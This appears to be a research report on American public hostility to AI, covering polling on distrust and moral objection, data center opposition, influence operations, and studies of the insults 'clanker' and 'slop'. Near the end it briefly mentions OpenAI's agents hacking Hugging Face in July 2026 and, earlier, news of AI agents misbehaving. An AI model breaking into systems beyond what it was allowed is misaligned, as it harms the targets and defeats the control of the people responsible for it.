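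Its figures for different groups of voters allow a rough check. The belief that America is rigged was far more common among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 (88%) than among Trump voters (41%). If that belief were a main cause of pessimism about AI, the two groups should also differ widely on AI. On the number of American jobs, Harris voters scored -53 and Trump voters -45, and on data privacy they scored -52 and -49. The gap was wider on the US economy, at -15 and -3.

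If the belief that the country is rigged were the only relevant difference between the two groups of voters, the 47-point gap in belief would account for the 8-point gap on jobs. Believers would then score about 17 points (8 ÷ 0.47) lower than everyone else, at roughly -55 compared with -38. Even people who don't think the country is rigged would be very gloomy about AI and jobs. These figures are only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the calculation leaves out everything else that divides the two groups, including Republicans' loyalty to a president who supports the industry. The estimate suggests that a sense of unfairness adds to the pessimism about jobs but isn't its main source.

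People also distinguish between liking a company and trusting it with AI. In the same research, 78% had a favorable opinion of Google and 76% of Amazon, both of which build AI and data centers, but only 26% trusted "Big Tech companies" to protect communities from the harms of data centers, compared with 49% for oil and gas companies. Fewer people liked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (29% favorable, 36% unfavorable), or Elon Musk's xAI (11% favorable, 33% unfavorable).

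Distrust of AI may depend partly on who is in power. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports that earlier research linked political conservatism to distrust of AI. Republicans were the more worried party under President Biden, but Democrats are more worried under President Trump. People may fear a powerful technology more when their opponents control it, though a single reversal is weak evidence for this.

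Wanting AI regulated is different from distrusting technology companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) statistically analyzed 14,239 responses and found that seeing AI as a high risk predicted people's preferences about regulation more strongly than trust in technology firms did. The coefficients were 0.63 for perceived risk and 0.13 for trust in one model, and 0.53 and 0.26 in another. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a 2023 German survey and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought existing regulation was adequate.

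Researchers disagree about how much distrust matters in the hostility toward data centers. Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, argues that it matters a great deal. Residents dismiss company promises about cooling, jobs and taxes without disputing the details, and there is no good evidence that data centers significantly raised electricity prices through 2024. He reasons that if the main practical complaint is so poorly founded, the anger must come from somewhere else. That doesn't follow, because people can be sincerely angry about a bill they wrongly blame on a data center, or about one they expect to get later. Blue Rose Research found that 59% of respondents believed more data centers would raise their bills.

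*Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the writer Andy Masley reviewed the polling and concluded that the main drivers of the backlash were not simply distrust of Big Tech or skepticism about AI. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) cites a July Fox News poll that supports him. Opponents of data centers gave energy and water as their top reasons, with dislike of AI far below. People do not always know their own motives, but setting aside the reasons they give would require better evidence.

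### Moral objection

Some people may object to AI because they think it is wrong whatever its results. Asking people whether AI is wrong isn't enough to identify this group. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements, including one that their use is morally unacceptable. The study acknowledges that such statements are poorly suited to detecting opposition that depends on results. Someone might call the weapons unacceptable because they expect civilian deaths, and change their mind if the weapons didn't kill civilians.

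De Mello and colleagues asked about this directly. Using representative samples of Americans, they studied attitudes to several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed a use outright, depending on which one it was. Most of these opponents showed three signs of moral conviction:

- Consequence insensitivity: they would still object if the benefits outweighed the harms.
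- Quantity insensitivity: they thought a little of it was as wrong as a lot.
- Universalism: they thought it was wrong everywhere, including in places where people accept it.

An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents of three of the four AI uses studied objected regardless of the risks and benefits. The exception was apparently chatbots. Since 44% opposed the least popular use, perhaps a fifth of Americans or more object to it on principle, compared with only a few percent for the most popular use.

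People who objected morally to one use of AI tended to object to the others. A statistical model with a single underlying factor fitted the answers best, which the researchers take as a sign of a general moral feeling about AI. People with moral objections usually defended them with practical arguments.

For the final study, the researchers went back to earlier participants after 75 and 573 days and gave them a task in which using AI would help them. A score one standard deviation higher on moral objection went with 42% less use of AI. (Someone one standard deviation above average objects more strongly than about five people in six.)

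*The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post summarizing the research, goes further than the data support. It says that when someone gives three reasons to oppose AI and each fails under mild scrutiny, "you're probably not watching someone think." But many people would never believe an assurance that AI is safe, so those who still object when asked to imagine that it has proved safe may be expressing distrust rather than moral conviction. Distrust could also produce the single factor, because a person who expects companies to lie would object to all four uses. The follow-up is better evidence, since the objections came before the behavior, but people who were already avoiding AI may have continued out of habit.

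In other studies, practical reasoning plays a larger part. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), five perceived qualities accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how acceptable people found different applications: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. Risk and benefit would hardly help predict the ratings if most people ignored consequences. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) examined the reasons people gave for their judgments. Reasoning from rules was most common for an AI elementary school teacher (30%) and an AI lawyer (22%), which were also the least acceptable uses. One participant supported an AI lifestyle coach but would oppose it if it "caused harm to even one person," an extremely strict moral standard that still depends on consequences.

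People may also use moral language in reaction to how others respond. A reader of Speak and Regret, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's newsletter, argues that it is reasonable for people to insist on a moral question about AI when they keep getting an answer to a smaller one.

The evidence that moral objection has grown comes mainly from news headlines. De Mello and colleagues analyzed 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was treated as a moral issue about as much as vaccines and genetically modified organisms were. According to the Marginal Revolution post, the sharpest spike came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. That fits the jump in Pew's measure of concern between 2022 and 2023, but headlines don't directly measure public opinion, and their writers may have been following the public's mood.

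### Manufactured or organic?

Some of the industry's supporters say outsiders created the backlash. After the protests in Utah, Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in Stratos, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers were "proxies for the Chinese government." Richards reports that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit. Others blame American activists. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) describes marchers outside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic as a small but vocal contingent.

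Foreign operations do exist. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. The operators posed as Americans and produced comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for rising power costs. This material then appeared on X alongside links to genuine news stories. But OpenAI said the efforts appeared to have little or no effect, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026). That judgment is credible partly because OpenAI needs data centers and would gain from blaming China for the opposition to them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, condemned the campaign but agreed that there are "legitimate questions about data centers" (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)).

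Alethea, a firm that tracks online influence, collected many more examples from Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Richards found that nearly all of them translated, reposted or rewrote the work of American journalists and researchers, such as thermal footage first shown on PBS. Alethea told him that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact."

American advocacy groups have played a more visible part. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) reports that climate activists have taken up local fights against data centers. Blue Rose Research tested messages about AI for Democratic candidates for governor. Johnston, a critic of the industry, concedes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, but adds that industry insiders and political groups are themselves promoting the claim that these warnings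 are a "psyop." In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026), Masley accepts that fringe groups with a foreign-aligned donor helped block projects in one or two places, but notes that they worked alongside many angry locals.

People who work with voters say the movement began with ordinary people. Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, called it "very much a bottom up, organic movement", and a state legislator told Alexander that residents had informed her about data centers, rather than the reverse. This testimony is weaker than it sounds, because Greenberg works for one side and a legislator would also hear from many angry residents if a well-organized campaign were behind them.

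The polls are more persuasive. In Blue Rose Research surveys published in March 2026, 43% of people had heard nothing about data centers being built in their own community, but 52% already opposed building them near where people live. Annenberg then found that opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and the summer, with majorities in both parties against local data centers. A few bot accounts that hardly anyone read could not have caused this opposition. Advocacy groups and national news coverage may well have contributed, and comparing similar towns with and without outside organizers would help show how much.

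### Warnings from company leaders

The AI industry may itself have fed the resentment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that half of all junior office jobs could disappear within five years and that unemployment could reach 20%. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that such talk served to impress investors and frighten businesses into adopting AI quickly, and that the companies realized "only belatedly" that it would cause a public backlash.

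Some of AI's strongest supporters agree that alarming talk about AI did damage. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, warning that irresponsible ideas "do have consequences". Both men have a reason to prefer this account, because it treats the problem as one of messaging. If Amodei's forecast is roughly right, people would have grounds to be angry even if he had never made it public.

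The argument fits the rise in pessimism about jobs, but direct evidence is scarce. People who have heard more about AI have presumably also heard more of these warnings, but in the Annenberg survey, hearing more did not predict a more negative outlook after accounting for AI use. Experiments in which researchers tell people their jobs are at risk provide better evidence of the warnings' effects.

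By May 2026 some AI industry leaders were sounding less alarmed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story linking AI to job losses "just too lazy", and OpenAI's Sam Altman also backed away from dire predictions, CTV News reports. Hostility might have eased over the following months if the warnings had been keeping it high. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good hardly changed between March and September, though by then news of AI agents misbehaving had given people new reasons to worry.

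## Studies of insults: "clanker" and related words

"Clanker" is much older than today's anger at AI. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from August 1958, when William Tenn called film robots "brainy clankers" in *Popular Electronics*, which sounds more affectionate than hostile. Later writers used the word more rudely. In a 1965 story by Fred Saberhagen, soldiers use it for machines that attack them in waves. In Frederik Pohl's novel *Gateway* (1977), a patient calls his computerized therapist a "crazy old clanker". People began insulting therapy chatbots the same way almost 50 years later.

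Star Wars made the word "clanker" familiar. In the 2005 video game *Star Wars: Republic Commando*, elite soldiers fight an army of robots that clank as they move. According to Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025), a soldier shouts "Back to the scrap heap, clankers!" after one battle. The animated series *The Clone Wars* brought the word to television in 2008, where soldiers also used it as slang for the enemy.

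People began using the word widely for real machines in the summer of 2025. In *How 'clanker' became an anti-AI rallying cry*, Tan reports that the etymologist Adam Aleksic traces this to people on X who had posted about needing a slur against robots. They wanted what Aleksic called "a means to lash out", and they found one in science fiction. If he is right, the hostility came before the word, at least among its first users. People who came across it later, in a funny video, may not have had a strong opinion of AI beforehand.

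The available figures on the use of "clanker" are crude. Axios' *Clankers* reports that one July post on X about calling customer service and reaching a clanker received more than 200,000 likes. Tan reports that posts about clankers had drawn hundreds of millions of views on TikTok and Instagram by the end of August. The view counts include multiple views by the same person and views of videos that criticize the word. The figures show that the word was very popular online, but not how many people said it or whether it changed anyone's mind.

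### Insults for machines, users and promoters

"Clanker" belongs to a family of insults with different targets.

| Target | Words | Usual complaint |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems and robots | clanker, wireback, tinskin, copperblood | The machine is useless, unwelcome or taking over |
| People who use AI | second-hand thinker, slopper, groksucker, prompstitute, cogsucker | They let a machine think, create or keep them company |
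| People who promote AI | AI bro | They sell or praise AI without regard for its harms |
| People who oppose AI | anti, Neo-Luddite | They stand in the way of progress |

Several of the insults for AI users are sexual, and others accuse users of being lazy. Prospect gives "second-hand thinker" and "slopper" as names for a middle-aged man who treats ChatGPT as his new best friend. "AI bro", adapted from the older "tech bro", attacks a type of person more than any machine. "Slop" targets AI output.

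In August 2025, Axios listed "cogsucker" alongside "clanker" as a name for an AI bot. Mütt (2026), in *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives*, found that it had come to refer mostly to people who have relationships with AI. The change matters because these people can read the insult and be hurt by it.

### Whether a word for machines can be a slur

"Clanker" is not a slur by one well-known definition, though headlines usually call it one. In a 2018 article, the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg wrote that a derogatory word is a slur only when it disparages people for properties such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or, sometimes, political ideology. Sailing enthusiasts call motorboat owners "stinkpotters", which is rude but not a slur. Nunberg thought that "tree-huggers", a right-wing insult for environmentalists, might qualify because the antipathy behind it is partisan. Axios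 quotes these passages and concludes that any jab at AI is better described as derogatory.

"Clanker" fails the first part of Nunberg's test for slurs, because a machine isn't a person. Insults for people are harder to classify. "Second-hand thinker" resembles "stinkpotter", because it mocks how someone does a task. "AI bro" and "Neo-Luddite" are closer to "tree-hugger", and would be closer still if attitudes to AI became a sign of party loyalty. "Cogsucker" is probably the best candidate for a slur, because it attacks people for whom or what they love and echoes a homophobic insult.

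Some people do not accept a definition that depends on the target. For a master's thesis on these words at the University of Tartu in Estonia, Tanel Mütt studied how people outside linguistics argue the point. Mütt collected 20 English-language news and magazine articles and coded how each defined the problem, explained it, judged it and proposed a response. Mütt also gathered 393 candidate items from 22 Reddit communities, then removed duplicates, irrelevant or unsuitable posts, and posts that used an insult without reflecting on it. The remaining 177 items were 118 passages in which people argued about the words and 59 memes, ranked lists and similar items kept for context.

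The journalists tended to call the word a slur more firmly in the headline than in the text. The headline and text differed in 14 of the 20 articles, and 13 of those 14 headlines called the word a slur without qualification. In the text, the journalists attributed the label to someone else, softened it or switched to terms such as "slang". Eleven articles raised a moral worry about the word, and most of them left it unresolved.

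On Reddit, people who denied that "clanker" is a slur most often argued that AI can't feel anything. Mütt calls this an argument about "target-standing", meaning whether the target is the kind of thing an insult can wrong. Some opponents replied that the machine's feelings don't matter, because the speaker is still practicing something that looks like a slur. Others replied that AI might one day have experiences or rights, and that people should not build up contempt in advance. A few said that nobody can be sure whether present systems feel anything.

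Some commenters offered elaborate theories of what makes a word a slur. One required a targeted group, social violence, oppression and a trait that people can't easily change. Another argued that a word's form doesn't determine whether it is a slur, citing a British insult for people of Pakistani descent that is simply a shortened nationality but is a slur because people have used it with contempt. By that standard "clanker" could become a slur through use, though it would presumably need a human target first.

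Many commenters conceded that "clanker" isn't a slur but said that people should avoid it anyway, because repeatedly expressing contempt makes the speaker more contemptuous, whether or not the target notices. Mütt found that other commenters rarely answered this argument in detail, and suggests that it is hard to answer. The argument is also hard to confirm, because shouting at a chatbot might make a person crueler or might only show that the person is in a bad mood.

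Mütt chose these discussions because they contained arguments about language, so they overrepresent people who enjoy such arguments. The discussions show what reasons people give, but not how many Americans, or even Reddit users, find the word offensive.

### The racism objection

The most serious complaint about "clanker" is that the jokes around it imitate racism against minority groups. According to Tan, the most popular kind of clanker video shows a future in which robots are second-class citizens, where characters object to "cross platform" marriage between humans and robots and drinking fountains are for humans only. "Wireback" alters an ethnic slur for Mexicans, and "tinskin" one for Native Americans. "Rosa Sparks" turns the civil rights activist Rosa Parks into a robot. Hajin Yoo, a culture writer whose TikTok video about the problem became popular, said that the trend "very quickly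 became a play on existing slurs for minority groups". By September 2025, people were criticizing skits that moved the racism of the 1950s into the 2050s, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes.

Critics worry that a speaker can enjoy a racist joke while claiming it is only about machines, and that the audience will learn to enjoy it too. This objection doesn't depend on robots having feelings. In some cases in Mütt's Reddit sample, people used AI insults in place of racial slurs. Commenters said the joke becomes plain racism in one variant, which blends "clanker" with a slur for Black people.

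Some defenders of "clanker" reply that the word comes from Star Wars and has never named a human group. That defense holds for "clanker" but not for "wireback", which is funny only to someone who recognizes the slur it is based on. Others say that putting an insult for software in the same category as real slurs is insulting to the people who face them. The linguist Nicole Holliday has described "clanker" as "punching up" because its users are mocking something powerful, and some commenters see it as resistance to corporations. Others think the jokes weaken racism by making it look absurd.

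One commenter argued that if enough people used "clanker" innocently, it would stop sounding like a slur. Another replied that wider use would make it easier for people who mean something else by it to hide their intent. Both could be right, because a common word is harder to condemn, whatever the speaker means by it.

The complaint is much stronger against the skits and the derived words than against "clanker" itself. A sketch with separate drinking fountains takes its premise from the history of segregation, while a customer who shouts "clanker" at an automated phone line takes nothing from that history. One Reddit user claimed that people now aim the word at Black people more often than at robots, but the view counts do not support this, and Mütt did not try to measure it. A study of arguments also cannot show whether the skits make viewers more tolerant of racism.

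Mütt notes that press articles seldom quoted members of the communities whose history the jokes draw on. An exception was an NBC News report that cited a Black community on Reddit and a Black TikTok creator. Many Reddit commenters wanted to defer to these communities, but this could turn into pressure on them, and some commenters criticized members of minority groups who defended the jokes or had said nothing.

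### Whether insulting a machine treats it as a person

Aleksic finds "clanker" paradoxical because slurs degrade people, so using one against a machine puts it among the beings that can be degraded. Five of the 20 articles in Mütt's sample included this idea. Prospect adds that programmers are celebrating because the verbal abuse shows that people think the machines are human enough to feel hurt.

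This is a weak account of what speakers believe. People call a bad car a "lemon" and swear at printers without supposing that either has a mind. The word "clanker" also draws attention to metal and noise. Slurs against people often work by treating them as less than human, but describing a machine as a machine does not degrade it. Mütt similarly argues that the term can deflate AI by presenting it as mechanical and ridiculous, when so much else about AI encourages people to imagine a mind.

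Some people do talk as if the insult could hurt an AI. Jay Pinkert, a marketing manager in Austin, Texas, tells ChatGPT to "stop being a clanker" when it is unhelpful. He told Tan that he wants to make it feel bad so that it will improve. Others avoid the word in case a future superintelligent AI takes revenge. But Pinkert explained that "we talk to these chatbots like they're human", so he was already treating the program as a person when he insulted it. The skits also present the robot as a person, by giving it a fiancée and a disapproving father-in-law.

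A slower effect, in which years of insulting machines might accustom people to thinking of them as someone, is harder to rule out. Researchers could test a short-term version by randomly assigning people to read about a customer who calls the software either a "clanker" or a "bot", then asking them to rate how likely it is to have feelings. Higher ratings among those who saw the insult would support Aleksic, and lower ones would support the view that the word makes software seem less like a person.

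### What the word does for speakers

Much of the word's appeal is humor. Harrison Stewart, a 19-year-old from Atlanta, made an eight-part TikTok series that began with a robot meeting its human father-in-law. He got the idea when a company emailed him an offer to create "his perfect AI girlfriend". But Stewart also told Tan that AI was "getting weirdly human" and that this made people uncomfortable.

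People also say "clanker" to vent, particularly about customer service. Pinkert, a ChatGPT user, said that insulting a chatbot "fulfills a human need to express frustration". He uses the word because he wants ChatGPT to work better, so counting every use of "clanker" as opposition to AI would misclassify him.

Mütt found that some Reddit users embraced "clanker" because it marked them as people who refuse AI. Others had the same worries about the technology but had stopped using the word because they feared sounding like racists or like people who offend for attention. One commenter called it "lame", complained that it made opponents of big technology companies seem out of touch, and wondered whether AI companies had planted it.

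"Clanker" mocks machines as clumsy, so it suits someone stuck on an automated phone line better than someone who fears that AI will become too capable to control. Sam Kirchner, who organized a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in August 2025, was glad that the word had become popular but thought it too mild. "It implies the machines don't work," he told Tan, whereas he saw the danger as machines that could get better.

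### Senator Gallego's call-center bill

The clearest example of "clanker" entering lawmaking came in July 2025, when Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, promoted a bill on call centers by writing that it would ensure "you don't have to talk to a clanker if you don't want to". The post went viral, according to Prospect. Gallego had chosen a good target, since callers frustrated by automated phone systems can agree with him without having a theory of AI.

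The bill was mainly about moving call-center work overseas. Its official title, in U.S. Congress' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), refers to companies that do this and does not mention AI. Employers would have to give the Department of Labor 120 days' notice before moving such work abroad, and the department would put them on a public list, according to the Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). Companies on the list would lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans. Gallego used an insult to advertise another part of the bill, the right to reach a human being.

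U.S. Congress records show that Gallego and Jim Justice, a Republican from West Virginia, introduced the bill on July 29, 2025, and that the Senate sent it to its commerce committee. A House version followed on August 12 and went to four committees. Nearly a year later, the Senate bill was still in committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, listed no hearings or amendments. In an October 2026 episode of America's Work Force Union Podcast, *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*, an official of the Communications Workers of America, a union, was still discussing the bill as a proposal. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

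The podcast's summary adds that Texas, Louisiana and New York have passed similar laws, but in the context of sending jobs abroad, so they are poor evidence that anger at chatbots changed anything. Most bills die in committee whatever language their sponsors use, so the insult probably didn't cause this one to fail. The insult brought the bill attention, and the senator gave the word some respectability. Mütt treats the episode as a sign that the term could spread into politics.

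### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule took effect on November 12. It applies only in extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026). Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and testing of the models remain acceptable.

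News outlets disagreed about the penalty for bullying Claude. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) presented the rule as a ban on people. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reported that the main penalty is that Claude ends the conversation, and that the policy does not explicitly mention banning anyone. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026), a reader's summary on the technology site Slashdot, mentioned possible restrictions on accounts.

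For *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making 'Clanker' a Slur*, Dellinger (2026) asked Anthropic what counts as abuse but had no reply by publication. A single "clanker" typed in irritation seems to fall under the exemption for frustration. A company's rule also could not make the word a slur in Nunberg's sense, because a slur in that sense has to insult people.

The reaction soon became an argument about whether Anthropic was treating software as human. The headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* called it a "huge debate". According to CubicleZombie, the company acknowledges that there is no evidence that Claude can suffer but thinks uncertainty about AI consciousness justifies caution. Dellinger read the policy as an extension of a belief within Anthropic that Claude is conscious, though Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder,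 has said he is "genuinely uncertain" whether AI models are.

The precautionary argument is easier to defend when a rule restricts users little, and the exemptions leave them free to do nearly everything they did before. Still, a formal rule that protects a model from cruelty suggests more strongly than jokes about clankers that the model has standing. Dellinger thought it might be a good idea to give abusive users a chance to cool down, but found it strange that Anthropic had focused on the model rather than the user. A rule focused on the user would have rested on the argument that cruelty is bad for the person who practices it, which Mütt's Reddit commenters found hard to answer, and would not have required anyone to decide whether Claude can feel.

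## Studies of slogans: "slop" and "F*ck AI"

People who call an AI-generated picture "slop" are complaining about what AI produces, and they usually blame whoever posted the picture or the website that recommended it. Artists who say that AI is theft are complaining about what went into the system, and they blame the companies that trained it. Either complaint can apply without the other. For example, a company could produce slop entirely from work it had paid for. "F*ck AI" doesn't specify a complaint, so listeners have to guess it from the speaker or the setting.

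### The origin and spread of "slop"

Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces "slop" from soft mud in the 1700s to food waste, such as pig feed, in the 1800s, and then to anything of little value. The pig feed sense is a little older than that, since Language Log's *Ask LLOG* (2026) quotes a 1747 essay in which pigs complain that the "nauseous Slop" left over from brewing and distilling makes them fat and unhealthy.

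Internet users were calling lazy, formulaic entertainment "slop" years before AI could generate it. In *What is "slop," exactly?*, Read suggests that this slang probably goes back to "goyslop", an antisemitic joke about cheap processed food that appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan in 2016. But Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, found a 4chan post from February 2010 that contains "slop". If that post used the word in the same sense, the joke can't be the source of the slang, though it may have helped popularize it.

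References to AI slop date back to at least 2022, according to Scientific American. In May 2024 a poet and technologist who writes as "deepfates" predicted on X that "slop" would become the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Two days later the programmer Simon Willison took up the idea in a blog post that helped popularize the term (Willison (2024), *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*). Willison used and recommended language models, and objected only to people sharing unchecked generated material with others who hadn't asked for it.

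The word was still rare that June, when a New York Times journalist asked the etymologist Adam Aleksic about it. In *the linguistic observer effect*, Aleksic recalls finding barely a few thousand search results, mostly from 4chan users and people in the tech industry. The media-monitoring company Meltwater counted about 461,000 mentions of "AI slop" in 2024 and 2.4 million in 2025 up to November 20. Mentions jumped in late March 2025, when people were using ChatGPT to copy the look of Studio Ghibli's animated films. Like the view counts for "clanker" videos, these totals measure attention better than hostility.

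Merriam-Webster announced "slop" as its word of the year in December 2025, and the American Dialect Society chose the same word in January 2026 at a session of more than 300 people. *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that "AI slop" had been a nominee the year before, but that by 2025 speakers could often drop the "AI" and still be understood. Merriam-Webster's editors found the tone "less fearful, more mocking" than other talk of AI threats. They also noted that people found slop annoying but "ate it up".

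### What people mean by it

Li and Banks, at Syracuse University, studied what ordinary users mean by "AI slop". They collected 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase, dated from January 2023 to October 7, 2025, from six forums. Some of the forums were about AI's failures and oddities, and others were about sites such as YouTube and Instagram. Li read the posts, looked at the linked pictures and videos, labeled each idea and grouped the labels into themes. Banks then checked the themes against the posts, and the two revised them together. A post could count under more than one theme.

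| Theme | Posts | What the posts contained |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Distorted images (108), immoral scenes (92), incoherent stories (63), falsehoods (39), objections to AI origin (35) |
| Platforms that push it | 110 | Cluttered feeds (43), declining websites (41), loss of control (30), suspicious likes and views (19) |
| Resistance | 103 | Blame (60), warnings of wider harm (25), action against slop (24) |
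| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment (68), nostalgia for the older internet (12) |

Many of the defects were cosmetic, such as merged bodies or a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit". Others were more serious. Users asked why so many of the videos showed animal abuse, and one described parents who gave up prescribed medical treatment after watching AI-generated advertisements.

The 35 posts that objected to AI origin are a different kind of complaint. When someone shared a generated picture with a message of acceptance for transgender children, one commenter liked the idea but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Better image generators would not satisfy that commenter, whereas many of the people who complained about distorted faces might stop once the faces look right. Li and Banks accept that visual defects may fade as the tools improve. Willison's distinction between slop and other AI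 content therefore holds for most of these posters, but not all.

Posters blamed platforms for recommending slop and for ignoring requests to stop. "It is actually coded to send me that", one wrote. Posters also blamed creators for making slop with minimal effort, advertisers for using or reposting it, and technology executives for promoting it. Li and Banks observe that users tend to blame people and companies rather than the AI systems.

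Only 24 posts described acting against slop, while 68 expressed some enjoyment of it. Most of the actions were typical of dissatisfied customers: blocking channels, reporting videos, canceling subscriptions or moving to another site. One person was thinking of going back to cable television. A few posts called for petitions or mass complaints. Some people had erased "a decade of viewing history" or clicked "not interested" hundreds of times, but the videos returned.

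The counts describe these six forums, not Reddit as a whole or the public. A forum about AI's failures, for example, will have many distorted images. Only one person did the initial coding, so it is unknown how often another reader would have sorted the posts differently.

### From pictures to people and companies

Some posters apply the word "slop" to people. After Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, liked an AI-generated image on Facebook, one wrote, "Mark Zuckerberg is AI slop." Others call the people who make or spread such content "sloppers", and some speak of "human slop" to stress that human decisions and incentives are behind it. Calling the maker of a bad video slop attacks that person's character or taste, not just the video.

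"Slopper" now also covers people who publish nothing. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words 20 April 2026* (2026) defines a slopper as someone who relies too much on chatbots to make decisions or find information. Willison's original objection doesn't apply to someone who asks ChatGPT what to have for dinner, because they aren't forcing the answer on anyone else.

Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026) lists "Microslop" for Microsoft and "Slopper Barons" for the wealthy people promoting generative AI. Amazon employees coined "Sloppenheimer" to mock their own company's AI. But the ending "-slop" has spread to things unrelated to AI. Read uses "carslop" for the many SUVs that look alike, and argues that slop comes more from a culture of convenient consumption than from any one technology. Counting every use of "slop" would therefore overstate hostility to AI.

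Critics targeted people as well as pictures from early on. Willison's post already called sharing unchecked AI content "rude". Within a week, the writer Cory Doctorow was using "slop" against bosses, who he said were calculating that they could sell "whatever slop the AI makes". O'Toole (2024) quotes his post in *Word*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Using "slop" as a name for the people and firms themselves is newer. Li and Banks don't break down their posts by date, so their study can't show how quickly that happened.

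### The argument against "F*ck AI"

Film director Guillermo del Toro said "Fuck AI" at the Gotham Awards in December 2025, just after thanking his designers, builders, makeup artists and composers. According to TheWrap's *Guillermo del Toro Declares 'F–k AI' During Gotham Awards Acceptance Speech*, the audience laughed and applauded. There the phrase was a defense of human craft. Someone wrote the same words on a window in Montreal beside an anarchist symbol and "SOCIAL WAR ON THE SMART CITY", which sounds more like a complaint about surveillance.

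The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni photographed that window. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that protest against AI in general ends up helping the industry. Their case is philosophical and sociological, with no experiment behind it, and it has five steps:

1. "AI" has no single referent. People use it for methods, particular models, applications, data centers and imaginary future machines. Experts have no agreed test for what counts as AI, and the things that go by the name may have no common essence.
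2. Using one word for all of them makes them look like a single thing with a will of its own. Philosophers call this reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a real object.
3. Alarm about this supposed thing resembles a moral panic, in which the media and authorities exaggerate a threat and turn on a scapegoat. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, the scapegoats are usually a marginal group. With AI, the heads of the companies are themselves raising the alarm, about their own products.
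4. The alarm benefits those companies. A product that could destroy civilization must be powerful, so investors should want it, and its makers seem best qualified to advise on regulating it. Attention also shifts from their decisions to the machine.
5. People who protest against AI as one thing repeat this picture and so strengthen it, whatever they intend. Laws meant to govern "AI" as a whole will fail for the same reason, because there is no unified thing to govern.

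The first step is a common view among critics of the industry. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna call "AI" a "marketing term" in a passage from *The AI Con* quoted in Voices of VR's *Socratic dialogue on the future of AI XR*.

Luccioni and LaCroix's best example of the confusion is a climate argument from Nvidia's Jensen Huang. He conceded in 2026 that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel over the next few years, but told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". His argument depends on listeners treating two kinds of AI as the same thing. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, the programs most useful for climate work are mainly small predictive models, while the data center boom is driven by large language models that need vastly more energy.

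They see a similar confusion in how people reacted when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the software.

### How well the argument holds up

These examples show companies profiting from a vague word, but not that protesters help them do it. Several steps of the argument are weaker than the first.

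A word with no agreed definition can still appear in an effective law, because legislators can write their own definition. Luccioni and LaCroix give an example that counts against their own argument. Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content, and they credit the rule with leading OpenAI and Anthropic to adopt watermarks. They could reply that marking content is a narrow requirement, even though it belongs to a general law. That would be a good reason to write specific rules, but protesters can use a vague slogan and still have lawyers draft a precise bill.

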